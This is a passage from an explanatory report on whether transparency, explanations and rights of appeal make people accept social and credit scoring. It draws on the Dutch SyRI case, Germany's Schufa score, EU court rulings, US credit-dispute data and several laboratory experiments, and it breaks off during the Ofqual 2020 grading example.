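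The Commission notes that the ban may cover rewards too, because preferential treatment leaves other people worse off. Anyone running a scheme like Bologna's would therefore need to show that its advantages were justified. The ban still applies when a human makes the final decision, if the AI's score is important enough to it. Scorers also have to show inspectors that their data are relevant and the treatment proportionate, which the Dutch state refused to do for SyRI.

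The ban still has large gaps. It covers only AI, so it would not apply to a village official who adds up points on a calculator, as in Rongcheng. It also might not have covered SyRI, if the model really was a simple decision tree. Ordinary credit scoring, insurance scoring and fraud detection remain lawful if they serve a defined purpose and comply with other laws, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains.

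The ban took effect on 2 February 2025 and penalties on 2 August, according to Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. National authorities must enforce it, but EU countries had not yet named all of them when the ban began. By then Dutch officials had already abandoned SyRI and Smart Check because of human rights law and local politics, so the ban was not the cause.

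### Scores still in use

Many European governments still score citizens. The Parliament Magazine's *What can the EU learn from the Dutch algorithm scandal?* reports that agencies in Denmark, France, Spain and Serbia were still using AI to look for benefit fraud four years after the Dutch scandal. France's welfare agency told Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its model for bias, and campaigners have challenged the model in court.

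One Danish algorithm, "Model Abroad", uses nationality to look for people who have moved away but still claim benefits. Amnesty found that 90% of the cases the algorithm opened were not fraud, Fortune (2024) reports. If fraud were as rare as in Amsterdam, where about 3% of applications are fraudulent, about 97% of random checks would find no fraud, so the algorithm could still spare honest people some investigations. But that would not answer the complaint of people it selects because of their nationality.

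Some of these systems share the features that caused trouble for the Dutch ones, including the use of nationality and claimants who can hardly do without the money, so those features alone cannot be enough to make a government give up a score. The Netherlands also had tens of thousands of families with documented grievances, a court that demanded an explanation, and city officials who published their own failures. Other countries may be at an earlier stage of the same process.

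Dutch authorities, too, still use data to look for fraud. In May 2026 a commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, NL Times (2026) reported. Rotterdam used its own welfare risk score from 2018, according to van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025), but later suspended it. In 2023 Lighthouse reported that the score was biased against women, parents and people whose first language was not Dutch.

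Amsterdam still uses an algorithm on poorer residents, but for a different purpose. Since July 2025 the city has used a tool to pick out applications that qualify for relief from local taxes, according to the Algorithm Register's *Discharge advice tool* (2025). Staff always make the final decision. De Zwart had suggested something similar during the argument over Smart Check, when he asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had never applied.

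## Does explaining a score make people accept it?

Dutch judges stopped SyRI largely because the state kept its model secret. Amsterdam explained Smart Check to its Participation Council, and the council still asked the city to stop. The two cases are hard to compare, partly because "transparency" covers three things that a scorer can disclose separately.

| What the scorer can disclose | Kept from | Disclosed to |
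|---|---|---|
| That it scores people | People whom SyRI flagged | Drivers who volunteer for telematics |
| Each person's score | American mortgage applicants in the 1990s | Americans since 2003 |
| How it calculates the score | Borrowers with a FICO score | S-Drive policyholders |

Showing a person's score to somebody else, such as a landlord, is different again, because it exposes the person instead of informing them.

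### A game with grades for fairness

An experiment at the Technical University of Munich comes closest to testing what an explanation adds. *Factors Influencing Perceived Legitimacy of Social Scoring Systems* (Loefflad, Chen and Grossklags, 2023) analyses data from 148 people, mostly students, who played a trust game for money in groups of four.

In each round, the game paired the players at random and gave everyone 10 units of money. The first player in each pair could send some or all of it to the second, who received double the amount sent and then chose how much to send back. If the first player sent all 10 units, the second had 30, so a fair return was 15.

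An "institution" scored how fairly people behaved as second players. Everyone started with 1,000 points and an A. Players who returned less than the fair amount lost one point per missing unit down to half of the money received, two points per unit between a half and a third, and four per unit below a third. Someone who received 20 units and returned nothing lost 5 + 6.7 + 26.7 points, or about 38. That left 962 points and a C, because scores below 985 earned a B and scores below 970 a C. Players could not win points back, and first players could look up a partner's grade before sending anything.

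One group of 50 players saw only their grades. Another 51 also saw their points, the cut-offs between grades, and hints about the penalties. Both groups knew about the scoring but neither learned the exact rule, so the experiment compares a grade alone with a partly explained one. The remaining 47 players had no scores and only received reminders to be fair.

Players who got the fuller explanation rated the system as more legitimate (3.78 out of 5, compared with 3.50) and its procedures as fairer (4.14, compared with 3.77). These gains were modest, and the one for legitimacy was barely statistically significant on a one-sided test, which checks only for an improvement. Among players who saw only grades, those who had enjoyed the experience thought the system fairer and more legitimate. The fuller explanation made this link too weak to detect.

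The explanation may have raised the ratings only indirectly. In the open version, second players returned 67% of what they received, compared with 59% in the version with bare grades and 52% without scores. People in the open version therefore had a more pleasant game, and they may have credited the institution for it.

Loefflad and colleagues also conclude that transparency raised "subjective privacy harm", which they measured by asking how much people felt controlled by the institution. Their averages do not support this, since the gap between the open group (2.90) and the other group (2.74) could easily be chance. But feeling controlled had a different effect in the two groups. In the open version, players who felt more controlled said they would return less if they played again, and in the other version they did not.

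### Harsher treatment of low scorers

*Social Scoring Systems for Behavioral Regulation* (Loefflad, Chen and Grossklags, 2024), a second paper on the same experiment, shows that the improvement came with harsher treatment of low scorers. When players saw only grades, they sent a partner with a C about 3.5 units less, out of a possible 10, than a partner with an A. In the open version, the gap was 6.7 units. Players in the open version probably punished low scorers more firmly because they understood what a low grade meant.

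Most players in the open version kept their A, so the figures for low grades rest on few people. Groups in the open version earned more, 15.0 units per person per round compared with 13.4, and their members' earnings were more equal. The open score therefore suited most players, who gave it higher ratings, but was hard on the few who had fallen behind and could not climb back. If the same happened outside the laboratory, average approval would rise while the people with most reason to object would be worse off.

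Publicly visible scores can also do harm when they have little to do with the matter at hand. Genevsky (2025), in *Social credit scores reduce interpersonal cooperation and trust*, gave people a score of A, B or C that supposedly reflected their answers about education, finances and moral behaviour but was actually random.

In the first of three experiments, 1,116 people recruited online played in groups of four. Each could put part of a 50-cent bonus into a common pot, which the game tripled and split equally. People contributed less when they could see the scores, and those with an A contributed least. In the second, 773 students played a trust game and sent an average of 0.17 credits less when they saw their partner's score. That drop is tiny and may partly reflect the order of play, because the round without scores came first.

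The treatment of low scorers is more worrying than the drop in the averages. Students returned less to low-scoring partners than to higher-scoring partners who had sent the same amount. In the third experiment, 557 students rated players after seeing each player's score and how much that player had given in an earlier round. The same generosity improved high scorers' ratings more than low scorers' ratings.

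In Munich, scores made people behave more fairly, while in Genevsky's experiments they made people less cooperative. One likely reason is that the Munich grade recorded how a player had behaved in the same game, whereas Genevsky's score was a label that players could not change. This fits the view that relevance matters more than openness. But Genevsky did not ask players whether they accepted the scores, so the experiments are evidence of harm but not of backlash.

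### What a bad forecast does to the person it describes

Bauer and Gill (2023), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, asked whether learning a score changes the behaviour it predicts. They recruited 566 people online to act as borrowers. An investor could keep 10 units or lend them all. A loan grew to 30 units, and the borrower chose how much of it to repay.

Borrowers first filled in a questionnaire. Most groups then learned that they would receive a forecast of whether they were likely to repay more than 10 units, the amount above which the investor gains. They chose a repayment for each possible forecast before finding out which one they had received. The table gives the average repayment when a machine-learning model made the forecast.

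| What the borrower knew | Good forecast | Bad forecast |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast existed | 12.15 | 12.15 |
| The investor had not seen the forecast | 13.22 | 10.45 |
| The investor had seen the forecast | 13.45 | 9.13 |

Repayments moved up or down towards the forecast, and when the investor had seen a bad forecast, the average fell below 10, so the investor lost money. Bauer and Gill suggest that a forecast gives people a starting point for judging what is normal, which would explain why it affected repayments even when the investor didn't know about it. They also suggest that a borrower who knows the investor saw a bad forecast and lent anyway can reason that the investor expected little. Repayments did not fall in this way when human experts made the bad forecast and the investor ignored it.

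Bauer and Gill's borrowers were playing for 10 cents a unit and faced no penalty for repaying nothing, so a real borrower would have much less freedom to repay less because of a bad forecast. Borrowers in the student-loan experiment that Kiviat cites instead behaved more as lenders would like once they knew their scores. This may be because a credit score goes up when people pay on time, whereas Bauer and Gill's borrowers made one decision and had nothing to work towards.

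If the effect holds outside the laboratory, showing people a bad score without a way to improve it would help make the score come true. Someone who repays less after being told they are a poor risk can no longer use their own record to show that the scorer was wrong.

### What the EU's highest court counts as an explanation

European law entitles some people to an explanation of their score. The leading case is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided on 27 February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by the bureau Dun & Bradstreet. The customer wanted to know how the bureau had reached its result.

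The Court held that people in this position can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, so a complicated formula is not enough. A company may be able to comply by telling people how far different data would have changed the result. If it wants to protect a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. National law cannot rule out access in advance just because a trade secret is at stake.

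Dana's lender could give her this kind of explanation without publishing its table of points. She scored 62 and needed 65. The lender could tell her that she would have scored 82 without the late payment, or 72 if she had used less than 30% of her card limits. Either score would have got her the loan. An American adverse action notice would name the late payment but need not tell her that she would have got the loan without it.

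### Schufa publishes a formula

Germany's main credit bureau, Schufa, has moved from a secret formula to a published one, which offers a test outside the laboratory. Schufa holds data on about 68 million people, nearly every adult in the country, and companies commonly check with it before opening a bank account or selling a phone contract. Verbraucherzentrale Hamburg, a consumer advice centre, complained that hardly anyone knew exactly how credit scores were calculated, although Schufa's website had a simulator that let people try out some of the factors.

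The federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv, 2025) surveyed people whose applications for loans or instalment purchases had failed. Of these, 40% said they were given no reason, and 24% said they were given one they could not follow.

Schufa launched its new score on 17 March 2026. It uses twelve criteria, down from around 100, according to *Neuer Schufa-Score* (Hesse, 2026). Biallo (2026), a consumer guide, explains that each criterion earns points that add up to a total between 100 and 999, so people can check the sum themselves. The criteria do not include age, sex, origin or name. Schufa calls it the world's first completely transparent credit score and says that people and companies now see the same number.

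Schufa's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score* reports that about 25% of the companies that used its older scores have switched to the new one, including eight of its 100 largest customers. Schufa expected about half of all customers to have switched by the end of 2026, and the transition runs until the end of 2028, partly because banks need their supervisors' approval. Until then, a person can calculate their new score exactly and still be turned down by a bank that relies on an old one.

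In September 2026 the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung reported that Schufa has other models besides the open score, including one for mortgages. Companies can get additional credit data on request, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026), though Schufa denied being less open than it claimed. Under the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* ruling, an explanation has to cover the procedure a company actually applied, so explaining the open score would not be enough for someone a bank had refused because of the mortgage score.

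How much Schufa must disclose is still unsettled. On 21 October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice set aside lower-court rulings on the question and sent four cases back to Dresden, according to ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026). A new section of the German data protection law, due to apply from November 2026, also sets rules for how transparent scores must be and what data they may use.

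### How Germans responded

More than 900,000 new users registered with Schufa or its partner app Bonify in the five weeks after the launch, according to BIIA's *SCHUFA Group revenue grows again in 2025* (2026). This shows that people were curious about their scores, but not that they approved of them.

The best evidence of what people disliked is vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), an analysis of complaints that reached consumer advice centres between March and May 2026. Some people did not understand why their score had changed, and those who asked Schufa sometimes got only a general description of the method. Others understood the criteria but objected to losing points for moving house, switching to a cheaper bank, or never having needed a credit card. One asked what their home had to do with their finances. A man with more than €300,000 in readily available money and no debts objected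 to his score of 695, and a 22-year-old complained that the criteria treated being young as a risk.

Before the new score, critics mainly attacked the secrecy of the formula. Once the criteria were published, people could object more specifically that some seemed irrelevant or penalised sensible behaviour. Kiviat's American respondents raised the same objections when they heard which data a company used. Explaining a score can therefore reduce one source of resistance and add to another. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether the formula looks reasonable once people see it.

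We cannot tell from the complaints how most Germans feel. Advice centres selected them because they were striking, vzbv says they don't show how common such problems are, and people whose scores rose had no reason to complain. Schufa also changed the formula when it published it. Some of the anger was about falling scores, which people might have resented just as much if the new formula had been secret. Members of the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, have asked the government about ratings that changed with the new formula.

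### Would people game an open formula?

Scorers have long argued that a formula stops working once people know it. Fair Isaac used this argument against disclosing credit scores, and the Dutch state used it to keep SyRI's model from the judges. The reasoning is sound in principle. A score relies on signs that usually go with reliable repayment, and people who know the signs can produce them without becoming more reliable. For example, Dana could borrow from her brother to pay down her card. She would owe as much as before but score 72 and get the loan. If many applicants did this, low card use would predict repayment poorly, and people who really owed little would no longer benefit from it.

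The problem is more serious when people can easily fake the data. Answers to a questionnaire are easy to fake, and Bauer and Gill did not tell their participants what the questionnaire was for, partly to prevent this. Payment records come from lenders, and the simplest way to keep a late payment off the record is to pay on time, so the formula encourages what the lender wants.

Telematics provides a better test than credit scoring. Jin and Vasserman's volunteers knew what the device recorded and drove more safely as a result, yet their scores still predicted their later claims. But they did not know how much each behaviour counted, so the study is stronger evidence for disclosing the factors than for disclosing the weights. Players in the Munich game also behaved more fairly when they saw more of the scoring. That score counted the behaviour it was meant to encourage, so players had little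 to fake.

Schufa's criteria are easier to satisfy without becoming a safer borrower. Some people told the advice centres that they felt forced to think about their score before changing provider or signing a contract. Someone who stays with an expensive bank to protect their score pays higher fees but is no more likely to repay a loan, so the scorer's data get slightly worse. One person suspected that rewarding people for keeping a credit card for 15 years benefited only the banks. These are isolated reports, but they suggest that people who game their scores may bear much of the harm.

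The argument for secrecy is stronger in fraud detection, where the people officials most want to find have a reason to hide. If a couple claiming benefits as if they lived apart knew that officials compared water use, they could leave a tap running in the empty flat. The state could still show its model to a judge in confidence, much as the Court of Justice requires for trade secrets. That would have addressed the Dutch judges' complaint that they could not check SyRI, but not their concern that people had no way to defend themselves against a risk report.

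Defaults among people with high Schufa scores could eventually show whether an open credit formula loses accuracy, because they would start to rise if it did. Loans made since March 2026 are too recent to show this. Testing the formula on older loans requires old records, and in July 2026 NDR and Süddeutsche Zeitung reported that Schufa was keeping such records on millions of people beyond the official retention periods, without the public's knowledge. According to banking.vision's *The Schufa shadow database* (2026), Schufa defended the practice by saying that its corporate customers use the records to test the current score.

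## Does a right to contest a score make people accept it?

An explanation tells people what counted against them, but it does not let them change the score. Germans who work out their new Schufa score and object to losing points for moving house still lose the points. A right to contest a score lets people act on such objections, though how much it helps depends on what they can contest.

### Four things to contest

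Dana's lender refused her a car loan because her file listed a payment as late when she had made it on time. She could contest the data, the calculation, the decision, or the use of a score at all. The table shows what each challenge would do about the false entry and what kind of fault it suits.

| What Dana contests | What happens to the false entry | Fault that this remedy suits |
|---|---|---|
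| The data | The bureau deletes it, and a new application scores 82 | A wrong record |
| The calculation | It stays, and the points still add up to 62 | An unreasonable weight or a mistake in the sum |
| The decision | It stays, but a reviewer who looks at new evidence may ignore it | A rule that does not fit her circumstances |
| The use of a score | It stays in the file, which a loan officer reads instead | A matter that no score should settle |

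If Dana had really paid late because she was in hospital, disputing the data would be useless, since the bureau would have nothing to correct. She would need a reviewer who could take her illness into account.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act mainly gives Americans a right to dispute inaccurate data. *The Scored Society* (Citron and Pasquale, 2014) cites a 2008 case in which the FTC took action against CompuCredit, a credit provider that had cut people's credit partly because they used their cards to pay for things like personal counselling. The records of these purchases were accurate, so customers could not have solved the problem by disputing their files, and somebody had to challenge the formula instead.

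Many people want to contest the scoring method itself. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) showed 58 people a refused home loan and asked what they would contest. Of these, 28 named the factors or their weights, and ten named the use of AI. Such challenges are harder to settle than a dispute over a date. According to Pursuit, the University of Melbourne's magazine, it is unclear on what grounds anyone can contest a result if the algorithm has done what its programmers intended.

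### Do people rate a system higher when it allows appeals?

In their main experiment, Yurrita and colleagues told 267 people about Kim, a fictional customer whose loan application a bank had rejected. They randomly varied whether the loan was for a house or a holiday, whether the bank explained the refusal, whether an employee checked the algorithm's low-confidence decisions, and whether Kim could appeal.

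A right to appeal raised ratings of the procedure's fairness. It explained about 14% of the variation in those ratings that the other factors did not explain, which psychologists usually count as a large effect. Explanations improved ratings of the information Kim received but did not clearly improve ratings of the procedure. The employee's checks made no detectable difference to ratings of the procedure either.

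Some participants read that Kim could send new information, which the same system would assess. Others read that a different person would make a new decision using only what Kim had already sent. The first kind of appeal would be much better for Dana because she could send a bank statement, while in the second a person would read the same false entry. Participants rated the two kinds about equally fair, so they seem to have responded more to whether an appeal existed than to what it could correct.

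They also doubted that an appeal gave Kim much of a say. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated Kim's voice in the process at −1.84 without an appeal, −0.81 with the chance to send new information, and −0.65 with a new human decision. Yurrita and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Vaccaro and others in which none of the appeal designs improved people's views of fairness.

Kim asked people to judge somebody else's refusal. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) put people in the applicant's position in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* They asked 1,919 American job seekers to each choose eight times between two imaginary hiring systems with randomly assigned features. The table shows how much each change in a feature raised the chance that people chose a system.

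| Change to the hiring system | Increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A human decides after AI suggestions, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| It wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants, instead of 30% | 28.5 |
| AI screens applicants and a human decides among the rest, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| A human reviews rejections on appeal | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
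| The employer gives a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent auditor checks for bias | 6.8 |

Job seekers chose systems that allowed an appeal about 58% of the time and systems that did not about 42% of the time, a difference of 15.6 points.

Wang and colleagues also tested why people value appeals. If people value appeals because they correct mistakes, they should value them more when the system makes more mistakes. Among 100 qualified applicants, an appeal process that reverses half of all wrongful rejections would help five people if the system wrongly rejected 10% of them and 15 if it wrongly rejected 30%. Yet job seekers valued an appeal about the same at both error rates, and the researchers could rule out a change of more than three points in either direction.

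They suggest that people value procedure partly for its own sake, perhaps because it shows respect. But job seekers may also have doubted that appeals would work at an employer that made so many mistakes, or simply have counted the good features in each column. *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review* (Lyons, Miller and Velloso, 2023) proposes another explanation, that people prefer human reviewers because they expect to influence them. It found this preference stronger among people who want more control over their lives. Someone who hopes to persuade a reviewer has a reason to appeal even if the first decision was right.

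Human involvement made no difference in Kim's case but mattered most to the job seekers in the other experiment. This is probably because Kim's bank used an employee only to check doubtful cases, while the employers let a person make the final decision.

No participant in either experiment spent time on an appeal or lost one. Wang and colleagues also found that job seekers rated their willingness to apply to employers that use AI in hiring at 3.24 out of 5, and the legitimacy of the practice at 2.85. People may therefore go along with a system whose procedure they distrust, at least when they need the job.

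### How people fare when they dispute a credit report

Real appeals take effort, and many people do not make them. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) describes a survey by Myers West of social media users whose content a platform had removed. Of these, 230 had appealed and 245 had not, some because they did not know how and others because they expected no reply.

The number of people who get help through the credit bureaus' own dispute systems is not public, according to ProPublica, so nobody outside the industry knows how well those systems work. The best official figures cover people who went on to complain to the CFPB. According to the CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025), about 52% of the complaints the agency sent to the three big bureaus from January 2024 to June 2025 were about wrong information or a poor investigation and came from people who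 said they had already tried to fix the problem with the bureau.

Around 90% of the people complaining about each bureau said they had disputed the problem before. Experian confirmed an earlier dispute at about that rate or higher, but Equifax did so in only about 37% of cases and TransUnion in about 30%. People can complain about several bureaus in one session, so the three probably received similar complaints. The gap between bureaus therefore more likely reflects how they record disputes than how honest the complainants are.

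Automation limits what a dispute can achieve. According to Cento Law, a law firm that advises people whose disputes have failed, the bureaus handle disputes through a shared system called e-OSCAR, which reduces them to short codes. If Dana sent a letter and a bank statement, the card company might receive little more than a code for a disputed late payment. It would then check its own records, find the same mistake and confirm it. In January 2025 the CFPB sued Experian, alleging that it had failed to investigate disputes properly and to delete wrong or unverified information.

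Complaining to the CFPB does not guarantee a better answer. The agency found near-identical replies that the credit bureaus had sent more than 1,000 times, and by mid-2025 all three bureaus were taking over 50 days on average to respond. ProPublica counts more than 2.7 million credit reporting complaints that have brought no relief since January 2025. Some of these were probably spurious, but nobody can tell how many from the totals.

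The route has since become longer. Cooley's *CFPB Adds Disclosures to Consumer Complaint Portal* explains that before people can complain to the CFPB, they must now dispute the error with the credit bureau, wait 45 days, and attest that they have done so. Companies then have 60 days to respond, so Dana could wait three and a half months for an answer. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2026) objected that the portal's new notices would deter complaints and misstated the law. The CFPB argues that people who abuse the process delay legitimate complaints.

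Americans' right to dispute credit reports often seems to work badly, but they still mostly put up with credit scoring. Their frustration has led to millions of separate complaints rather than a campaign against scores. Renters with the same right have gone to court, partly because corrections usually come too late for them to get the apartment. Speed may matter to borrowers too. Wang and colleagues mention an earlier study by Lyons and others in which rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who carried it out.

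### When producing a score counts as a decision

European law lets people contest some automated decisions, as well as the data behind them. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that seriously affect them. It allows exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. If a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still put their own case, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in.

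Credit bureaus seemed to fall outside this rule because they could say they only supplied a number and the lender made the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* on 7 December 2023. According to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, a German who had been refused credit because of a Schufa score asked how the scoring worked and requested that the data be erased. The administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

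The Court of Justice of the EU ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under the GDPR if the company receiving the score "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to make, carry out or end a contract. This can apply even when the lender does not refuse people automatically, as long as the score makes them ineligible in practice, according to National Law Review's *CJEU Decides on Use of Automatically Generated Scoring Values* (2023).

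Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the ruling puts the duties under Article 22 on the bureau as well as the lender. Mikhail Arroyo's mother had no such clear party to challenge, because the landlord and CoreLogic each held the other responsible.

Suppose Dana lived in Germany and a bank turned down almost everyone below a certain Schufa score. She could contest the score itself with Schufa, as well as any entry in her file. If the bank's staff weighed the score against her income and often lent to people with low scores, Schufa's scoring would probably not count as a decision. Banks and bureaus therefore have a reason to describe the score as one factor among many, and applicants can hardly check whether that is true.

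The Court did not ban credit scoring but sent the case back to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether an exemption in German law allowed it, according to Michalsons. A right to human review also does not settle what the reviewer should consider. An employee who only added up the same points would reach the same total. In 2026, more than two years after the ruling, people complained to German advice centres about what the new Schufa score counted, so a right to contest had not removed those objections.

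### Due process for scores

Citron and Pasquale proposed a broader set of rights for the United States. They start from due process, the principle that a government must give people notice and a fair chance to respond before it takes something important away. Private scorers are not governments, but their scores can decide who gets a home or a job, so Citron and Pasquale argue that the same values should apply. They divide scoring into four stages:

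1. **Gathering data.** People could inspect and correct their data and find out who supplied it.
2. **Calculating the score.** The method would normally be public. If a trade secret deserved protection, experts would review it in private.
3. **Passing the score on.** Scorers would have to tell people who received their scores.
4. **Using the score.** Scoring systems would need licences and audits before employers, insurers or health care companies could rely on them.

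They also want each system to keep a permanent record, or audit trail, of the facts and inferences behind every score, so Dana could see that the late payment had lowered her score by 20 points. Software could also let people test how a choice would affect their score before they make it. In one of their examples, a woman has a bill 30 days overdue. She can pay it now with an expensive payday loan or earn the money in about 40 days by working overtime. If she knew that waiting would lower her score by five points and not 100, she could avoid the loan.

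Citron and Pasquale proposed that the FTC get access to scorers' data, source code and programmers' notes, and run invented cases through their systems, to find faults that no individual could spot. They expected little gaming of an open formula because they thought most signs of good credit would be expensive to fake. They saw little chance that Congress would adopt their ideas soon, and suggested that the FTC could begin with its existing powers against unfair business practices.

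Audits could improve accuracy more than appeals, because correcting a formula helps everyone it scores. But they may do less to win acceptance. The job seekers in Wang and colleagues' experiment valued a bias audit less than half as much as an appeal, perhaps because an audit gives a rejected applicant no way to challenge the decision. The experiment included only bias audits, so people might value a check on overall accuracy more.

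### Do appeals protect faulty systems?

Some critics think that individual remedies can do harm by leaving a bad system in place. *Shaping Our Tools*, which concerns software for lawyers and other professionals, criticises heavy reliance on costly legal remedies that address damage case by case after it has happened. It proposes designing systems that people can question while using them. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) adds that institutions built their existing appeal processes to catch human errors, and that few people have asked whether these processes suit algorithms. Unlike a tired official's one-off mistake, an error in a formula is repeated in thousands of cases, and a reviewer who sees one case at a time may not notice.

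Disputing an error in a tenant-screening report may correct only that report. If Dana Lopez gets Daniel Lopez's eviction case removed from hers, the company can still attach it to another D. Lopez. When the big credit bureaus agreed to stop adding public records without better proof of identity, they also protected people who had never complained.

Appeals may also resolve the complaints of the people most likely to fight the system. Mary Louis sued SafeRent after her property manager refused to hear an appeal. If a sympathetic manager had reconsidered her case, she might have got the apartment and might not have sued, and SafeRent might still be scoring other voucher holders.

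A harsher objection is that appeals make people trust systems that do not deserve it, and the experiments give this some support. An appeal increased support for a hiring system that wrongly rejected 30% of qualified applicants as much as for one that wrongly rejected 10%, and participants in Kim's case hardly distinguished between appeals that would correct different faults. A scorer could apparently gain goodwill by adding an appeal that rarely changes anything. Human review can be an appeal of this kind, since Wang and colleagues cite research showing that reviewers may defer to the recommendation they are supposed to check.

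However, participants knew only that an appeal existed, not whether it worked. People who have lost a real appeal know more about whether the process works, and a useless one may anger them more than having none, but neither experiment tested this. If appeals quickly correct most errors, people have good reason to trust the system more.

Appeals can also reveal faults in a system, but only if somebody looks for patterns in them. Hundreds of successful disputes about late payments at one card company would suggest that it is recording payments wrongly, though a single dispute would reveal little. Credit bureaus receive these disputes and could look for such patterns, as could regulators if the bureaus had to publish the results.

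## Do people judge the procedure or their own result?

Appeals matter most to people who get a bad result, and most people scored by lenders and insurers don't. The rival explanation, outcome favourability, is that people call a regime fair when it gives them a good result. If that explains most of their judgements, openness and appeals matter little, and backlash depends on how many people lose, how visibly they lose and whether they can organise.

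### A game score that follows players into the city

Loefflad and Grossklags (2024), in *How the Types of Consequences in Social Scoring Systems Shape People's Perceptions*, tested this in laboratories at two German universities with 375 people who had passed an attention check. The participants played 18 rounds of a trust game much like the one in the earlier Munich experiment on transparency. Players start with 1,000 points and lose some whenever they return less than a fair share.

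This time nobody else could see a player's score, so a low score had no consequences during the game. Players knew only that their score would matter in an imaginary situation afterwards. At the end, 283 players had a good score (more than 985 points) and 92 had a bad one.

Each player then read that their city had introduced a similar scoring system. In one version, a good score brought cheaper tickets and priority seats at cultural events. In the other, the player was applying for a master's degree, and a good score would improve their grade enough to get them in. Low scorers read that they would get no discount, or that the university had turned them down. Both uses were unrelated to sharing money in a game, so they violated contextual integrity. The table gives the average ratings out of 5.

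| What players rated | Good score | Bad score |
|---|---|---|
| How favourable their treatment was | 4.17 | 2.60 |
| Fairness of the procedure | 3.70 | 3.38 |
| Legitimacy of the system | 3.34 | 2.90 |
| Loss of privacy | 3.16 | 3.60 |

High scorers rated the system higher on every measure, so their own results mattered. But players' scores, the stakes, computer skills and general privacy concerns together explained only about 5% of the variation in legitimacy ratings. Even low scorers rated the procedure above the midpoint of the scale.

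The gap in legitimacy may also overstate the effect of the result, because players' scores depended on their own behavior. Someone who keeps most of the money may reject the system's idea of fairness whatever score they get, and the legitimacy rating was based partly on whether players thought the system shared their sense of right and wrong.

Raising the stakes from theatre tickets to a university place did not change how legitimate the system seemed to people, though they agreed that the university place mattered more. High scorers did feel more respected when their score got them into university. But nobody actually lost a degree, so the stakes may matter more outside the laboratory.

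Loefflad and Grossklags also asked players how much they would return if they played again and received 20 units, when 15 would be fair. High scorers said 14.5 on average, about the same share as they had returned the first time. Low scorers said 12.7, a much larger share than before. High scorers who found the system more legitimate planned to return more. Loefflad and Grossklags found no such link among low scorers, and suggest that these players felt coerced. The experiment had only 92 low scorers, so it could have missed a weak link, and the link among high scorers was weak too. If the finding holds, better behaviour by low scorers is not evidence that they accept the score.

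### When somebody else gets the result

People prefer decisions with good results even when they have nothing to gain from them. Martin and Waldman (2022, *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*) ran nine online surveys, each of 384 to 538 Americans, who read short descriptions of a computer program making a decision about a stranger. The program chose advertisements or songs, took down videos, hired people for a grocery store or settled insurance claims.

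Depending on the survey, the researchers randomly varied whether the result was good for the stranger, whether race or the day of the week had influenced it, and what safeguard the company offered. Participants then rated, from −100 to 100, how much they agreed that the decision was legitimate.

| What participants read | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| The result only | 33 | −4 |
| The person can appeal | 36 | 18 |
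| Race partly determined the result | −34 | −44 |
| Race partly determined the result, and the person can appeal | −25 | −33 |

Good results raised ratings by 37 points among people who gained nothing from them, so self-interest cannot explain the gap. More likely, some of the bad results looked like mistakes. In the music example, the program played songs totally unlike those the listener enjoyed. Ratings for good and bad results differed by 60 points for advertisements and songs, compared with 27 for jobs and insurance claims, where a refusal may be correct. Martin and Waldman suggest that people expect a program to get easy decisions right and judge it more harshly when it does not.

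A right to appeal offset more than half of the drop in ratings after a bad result and barely changed ratings after a good one. This comparison draws on separate surveys. In the survey that compared safeguards directly and also told people the result, ratings were only 8 points higher with a right to appeal than with a notice that a computer had made the decision. Audits, impact assessments and a professional overseeing the program made little difference or lowered the ratings.

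Unlike Loefflad and Grossklags, Martin and Waldman found that higher stakes reduced legitimacy. But they compared quite different decisions, so people may have objected to algorithms in hiring and insurance for reasons other than the stakes.

### How Ofqual graded a class without exams

England's 2020 exam grading tested this on a much larger scale. In March the government cancelled A levels, the exams that most school-leavers' university places depend on, because of the pandemic. It told the exam regulator, Ofqual, to arrange calculated grades that followed a similar pattern to earlier years. Teachers submitted the grade they thought each student would most likely have achieved and ranked the students in each subject.

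Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) works through an example of a school with 35 students in one subject:

1. Ofqual took the school's grades in the subject from 2017 to 2019.
2. It compared this year's students with the earlier ones by their results in GCSEs, the exams students take at 16. This year's group was slightly stronger, so it raised the predicted grades a little.
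3. It went down the teachers' ranking and gave out grades until they matched the prediction as closely as possible.

| Grade | Share who got this grade or better, 2017–19 | Predicted share for 2020 | Students who got this grade in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 6.7% | 7.9% | ranks 1–3 |
| A | 19.1% | 22.7% | ranks 4–8 |
| B | 42.7% | 47.5% | ranks 9–17 |
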